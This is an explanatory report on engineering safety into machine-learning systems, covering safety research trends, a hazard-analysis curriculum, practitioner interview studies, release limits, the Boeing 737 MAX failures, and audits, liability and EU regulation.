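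Direct philanthropic funding seems too small to explain the growth. Authors thanked Open Philanthropy far more often than any other philanthropic funder, but in only 120 of the safety papers, or about 5 percent. The share of papers with a link to a known safety organisation or funder fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. These figures miss some links, and funders can influence people they don't pay, for example by supporting early work that others build on.

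Safety researchers do earn citations, one of the usual academic rewards. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. This suggests that the field does not ignore published safety work. However, a few famous papers can raise an average a lot, and ETO's broad definition of safety includes popular subjects such as explanation and adversarial attacks.

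The mix of subjects matters more for system safety than the total number of papers. Of the 2,328 conference papers, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 457 were about alignment training. Only nine were about control, meaning safeguards against the model itself. None of the 17 categories was for hazard analysis or for testing integrated physical systems. Papers on these subjects may appear under other labels or at engineering conferences, but the rise to 8.3 percent is not evidence that researchers are doing more of this work.

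Companies that build physical products publish some safety research too. Robert Bosch, which supplies parts to car makers, had 93 articles in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024. It was the only one of the ten most prolific companies whose main business is not computing or the internet. ETO's broad definition of safety research would count both a new robustness method and a test of a complete braking system, so the 93 articles don't show how much research Bosch published on whole vehicles.

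## Training researchers and organising teams for system safety

Even if conferences and funders reward a researcher for studying a whole car, she still has to know how to do it. The National Academies committee wants graduate courses that combine machine learning with systems safety, security and the study of how people work with machines. She also needs an employer that is willing to change the product in response to her findings.

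### What each field needs to learn from the other

Machine learning researchers need to learn to ask what a system does after a wrong prediction, and how much time it has to do it. *Safety*, the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, describes ways to check whether small changes to an image would change a model's answer. These checks often take as much computation as running the model several thousand times. If one run takes 10 milliseconds and a check needs 3,000 runs, the check takes 30 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 500 metres. That is too slow for deciding whether to brake, even if the method works well in a paper.

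In flight-control software, safety engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but for a learned component they have to learn to trace it to training examples and tests. They also need to know how to catch shortcuts like the bear detector's reliance on snow, for instance by changing the backgrounds of test images.

Carnegie Mellon University teaches both groups' skills in its course Machine Learning in Production. Christian Kästner's textbook of the same name treats every model as an unreliable component, so students learn to plan for mistakes, for example by letting users undo an action, blocking dangerous commands outside the model, or keeping one part's error from spreading to others. Its chapter *Safety* suggests inserting wrong predictions into a running product so that its developers prepare for them. For a car, developers could do this in a simulator, since it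 would be reckless on a public road.

### A short curriculum

A course could put machine learning and engineering students in the same teams and give them one system for the whole term, such as a simulated sidewalk delivery robot.

| Session | Task |
|---|---|
| 1. Hazards | List what the robot must not do, before seeing its model |
| 2. Learning from data | Train a detector on images with a planted shortcut, then find the shortcut by changing the backgrounds |
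| 3. Metrics | Choose between two detectors when the one with the better average misses more wheelchair users |
| 4. Design | Replace some right predictions with wrong ones, and add safeguards until the robot copes |
| 5. People | Secretly operate the robot by hand while a test user says aloud what she thinks it is doing |
| 6. Evidence | Present a safety case to another team that has the power to refuse the release |

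The fifth task combines two methods the National Academies committee suggests for finding out what users understand about a system. It would probably be the least familiar to both groups of students.

Students should also learn how the tools can mislead them. FMEA commonly ranks failures by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance could score 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and get attention first. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the detection scale as running the other way, from least to most likely to be detected. Scored that way, a failure that everyone notices would rank above an equally severe and frequent one that nobody can detect.

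For the final exercise, each team could receive an unfamiliar system with 12 planted flaws, some in the model, some in the connections between parts and some in the operators' instructions. Each team could list at most 20 hazards, so that it can't find every flaw by listing everything it can think of. The teams would then repair the system, and the teacher would run it in simulation and count the injuries.

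To judge the course itself, the teacher could choose half the teams at random to do this exercise before the course and have the other half do it afterwards. The number of teams needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the teams' results and δ is the smallest improvement worth detecting. The two constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. If σ and δ are both two flaws, each group needs 16 teams. With three students per team, the two groups need 96 students in total, so several universities might have to pool their results. Such a trial could show that the course makes students better at finding and fixing planted flaws, but not that their later products hurt fewer people.

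### What practitioners make of hazard analysis

In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique, taking about five minutes for each. Participants then spent about ten minutes discussing how they might apply each method to a system they had assessed.

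The participants strongly agreed that such methods would give their work a useful structure. They thought STPA was better at including users and surroundings, but were less familiar with it than with FMEA. They were unsure how either method would work for a model with no defined application.

Many of the obstacles they described were organisational. Companies rewarded product teams for launches and research teams for papers. Some ethics reviews were optional, and the people who assessed a component did not always have the power to act on their findings. One researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which is essentially the second step of STPA.

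These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, and only two of the 30 were engineers. The interviews also left too little time for proper feedback on STPA's last step. Five minutes is far less than the method requires. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius estimates that even someone already working in system safety needs a few weeks to learn STPA. He recommends that AI companies without a structured method try it on something narrow first.

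For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight about their current practice: four in industry, three consultants and one university teacher. Formal hazard analysis took place mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, teams often skipped it because it seemed slow, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about one might make them culpable. One participant had tried a new method at a company that liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the schedule. Another participant's team usually left a designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

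A sample of eight people recruited through personal contacts can't show how common these problems are. The researchers had expected more of the 37 people they approached to take part, and they suspect that many found the subject too sensitive. Two participants asked to see the questions in advance.

Software might help if time and expertise are the main obstacles. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used the language model GPT-4o for much of an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people whom the app might affect, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and then merged the hazards into 50. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The researchers say that without the analysis they would not have anticipated many of the hazards, such as the app recommending a trail during dangerous conditions.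 The later steps also showed that nobody was required to check the monitoring dashboard in their own design.

However, developers may spend the time they save on writing an analysis reading it instead. With 10 to 15 remedies for each of 50 hazards, a developer would have 500 to 750 to consider, which would take 17 to 25 hours at two minutes each. The researchers developed remedies for only three hazards: poor personalisation, missing performance monitoring, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They did not choose sending hikers out in dangerous conditions, which seems far more likely to kill someone. This may not matter in a demonstration, but a busy product team could easily make the same choice. The work had no outside participants and no comparison with a team that did not use the language model. Kästner also wrote the textbook that teaches hazard analysis.

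None of these studies shows that training leads to safer products, because none followed a product after release. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) is also an interview study, though its sample of 35 IBM developers who build AI agents is newer and slightly larger. The closest evidence comes from other fields, where research cited by Kroll and colleagues found that team training substantially improved safety when it helped people overcome hierarchy and rigid roles. This suggests training will do little in a company where nobody is allowed to contradict the project manager.

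### Who can delay a release?

The National Academies committee wants the team that verifies and validates a system to be separate from the teams that write its requirements and build it. For learned components, the verification team should also write its own requirements for test data, and a separate group should collect the data. Builders who never thought about wheelchair users will probably leave them out of their test images too.

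Independent staff still need to join the project early. Before a car maker chooses its cameras, a safety engineer can ask for ones that work well at night. A month before launch, the same request could mean redesigning the front of the car, and managers will be tempted to refuse. Safety staff could therefore work with the project from the start but report to someone outside it. They also need access to information. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees complained that engineers withheld details from a safety team they didn't consider technical enough.

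Even well-informed critics achieve little if managers can ignore them. Kroll and colleagues describe a partial solution from site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. A service might have an "error budget" of 0.1 percent downtime, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once outages use up the budget, the team delays new features. Executives can often override the rule, but must then explain the decision in a formal review. The rule helps because executives agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay.

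A car maker could set a similar limit on near misses, but it would need enough test driving for the limit to be useful. For example, an acceptable version of the software might average two near misses per test stage, and six or more would stop the release.

| Test driving | Near misses that stop the release | Chance of stopping an acceptable version | Chance of stopping one with three times as many near misses |
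|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 6 or more | 1.7% | 55% |
| Four times as much | 15 or more | 1.7% | 98% |

Managers can also change the calculation when they dislike the result. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger its bond portfolio. Its risk department then changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which helped trigger the run that caused it to fail. Someone outside the project should therefore have to approve any change to a release limit.

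Such a limit also depends on people reporting near misses. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later occurred. The bonus encourages employees to look for hazards, but they get nothing if the company prevents the failure. A bonus for reports that lead to a design change would make more sense.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. If near misses fall from 200 to 150 a year while the share that staff report rises from 20 to 40 percent, reports rise from 40 to 60. A manager whose bonus depended on a low count would have a reason to discourage reporting. Aviation protects people who report. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which, unlike the regulator, has no power to punish them.

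### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had formal safety procedures and a government regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two of its 737 MAX aircraft nevertheless crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities related to MCAS. Their account is brief and draws on an earlier article, so readers may want to compare it with official investigations.

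The transport committee of the US House of Representatives largely supports it in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and the committee concluded that financial pressure led the company to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down differences from earlier 737s.

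The committee describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a result he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the committee, Boeing did not share the simulator result with the FAA.

The FAA had also authorised some Boeing employees to check the company's work on the agency's behalf, but they still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

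Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first crash, gives less support to the claim about business pressure. Its 2019 report lists nine contributing factors, and commercial pressure is not among them. Several concern Boeing's design, including MCAS's dependence on a single sensor and mistaken assumptions about pilots. Others concern a badly calibrated replacement sensor, incomplete maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. However, accident investigators often concentrate on the aircraft and its operation, and the House committee had access to internal Boeing documents about costs and schedules. There is good evidence that Boeing was under pressure and made unsafe decisions, but it is harder to tell how much the pressure contributed to each decision.

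### Pressure from outside the company

Outside rules can discourage a company from overruling its safety staff. Kroll and colleagues argue that voluntary commitments can work when safety also serves a firm's long-term interests, as avoiding downtime does for an internet company. When safety conflicts with those interests, the pressure has to come from regulators or others outside the company.

Independent audits are one source of such pressure, but an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may have the same conflict of interest as the FAA's representatives at Boeing. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and has no legal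 force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty under it.

Incident reporting lets companies learn from each other's accidents. The National Academies committee wants an independent body to analyse incidents and near misses involving machine learning in safety-critical systems. It also wants manufacturers to be required to remove the known causes from systems already in use. Otherwise, an investigation might improve next year's cars but leave the same fault in cars already on the road.

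Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm, but Martelaro and colleagues found that it can also discourage them from looking for hazards. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) partly addresses this. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. This makes it riskier to hide a hazard analysis. But a company that never did an analysis has none to disclose, so liability works better alongside rules that require one.

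Product rules can require both the analysis and a test of the whole system. According to *Safety*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires three kinds of evidence for a new medical device with a learned component: an offline test of the model, a clinical trial of the entire product, and proof of a sound engineering process. A good benchmark score could help only with the offline test.

The EU's AI Act will require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classifies as high-risk, but the EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Companies have more time to prepare, but until these dates the Act will not require this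 work for the systems they release.

### Do such rules only produce paperwork?

*Safety* warns that a team can satisfy a rule with a table that lists only the hazards it has already dealt with. Such a table may protect the company from liability after an accident, but it does little to prevent one. Kroll and colleagues add that many irrelevant documents can be worse than none, because they hide important information. They also point out that researchers have rarely tested whether documenting AI systems makes anyone safer.

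This is a good argument against rules that require only documents, but a weaker one against regulation in general, because without rules many companies seem to do no formal hazard analysis. The people Martelaro and colleagues interviewed reported such analysis mainly in industries where regulators require it. Some of that work is probably superficial, but a regulator can at least inspect a poor analysis and demand a better one.

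Regulators can also check whether the documents affect decisions. An auditor could pick ten hazards from a company's list and ask what the engineers changed because of each one. She could also pick ten recent near misses and check whether the analysis had included their causes. An analysis that had missed seven of the ten would be poor, however long it was. The second check is harder to prepare for because a company can't choose which near misses will happen, although it might fail to report some.

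An auditor also needs to see the original test results. An auditor who read only Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds might have accepted it, since it matched federal guidance. The record of a test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond would have given her a reason to question the design before the aircraft carried passengers.
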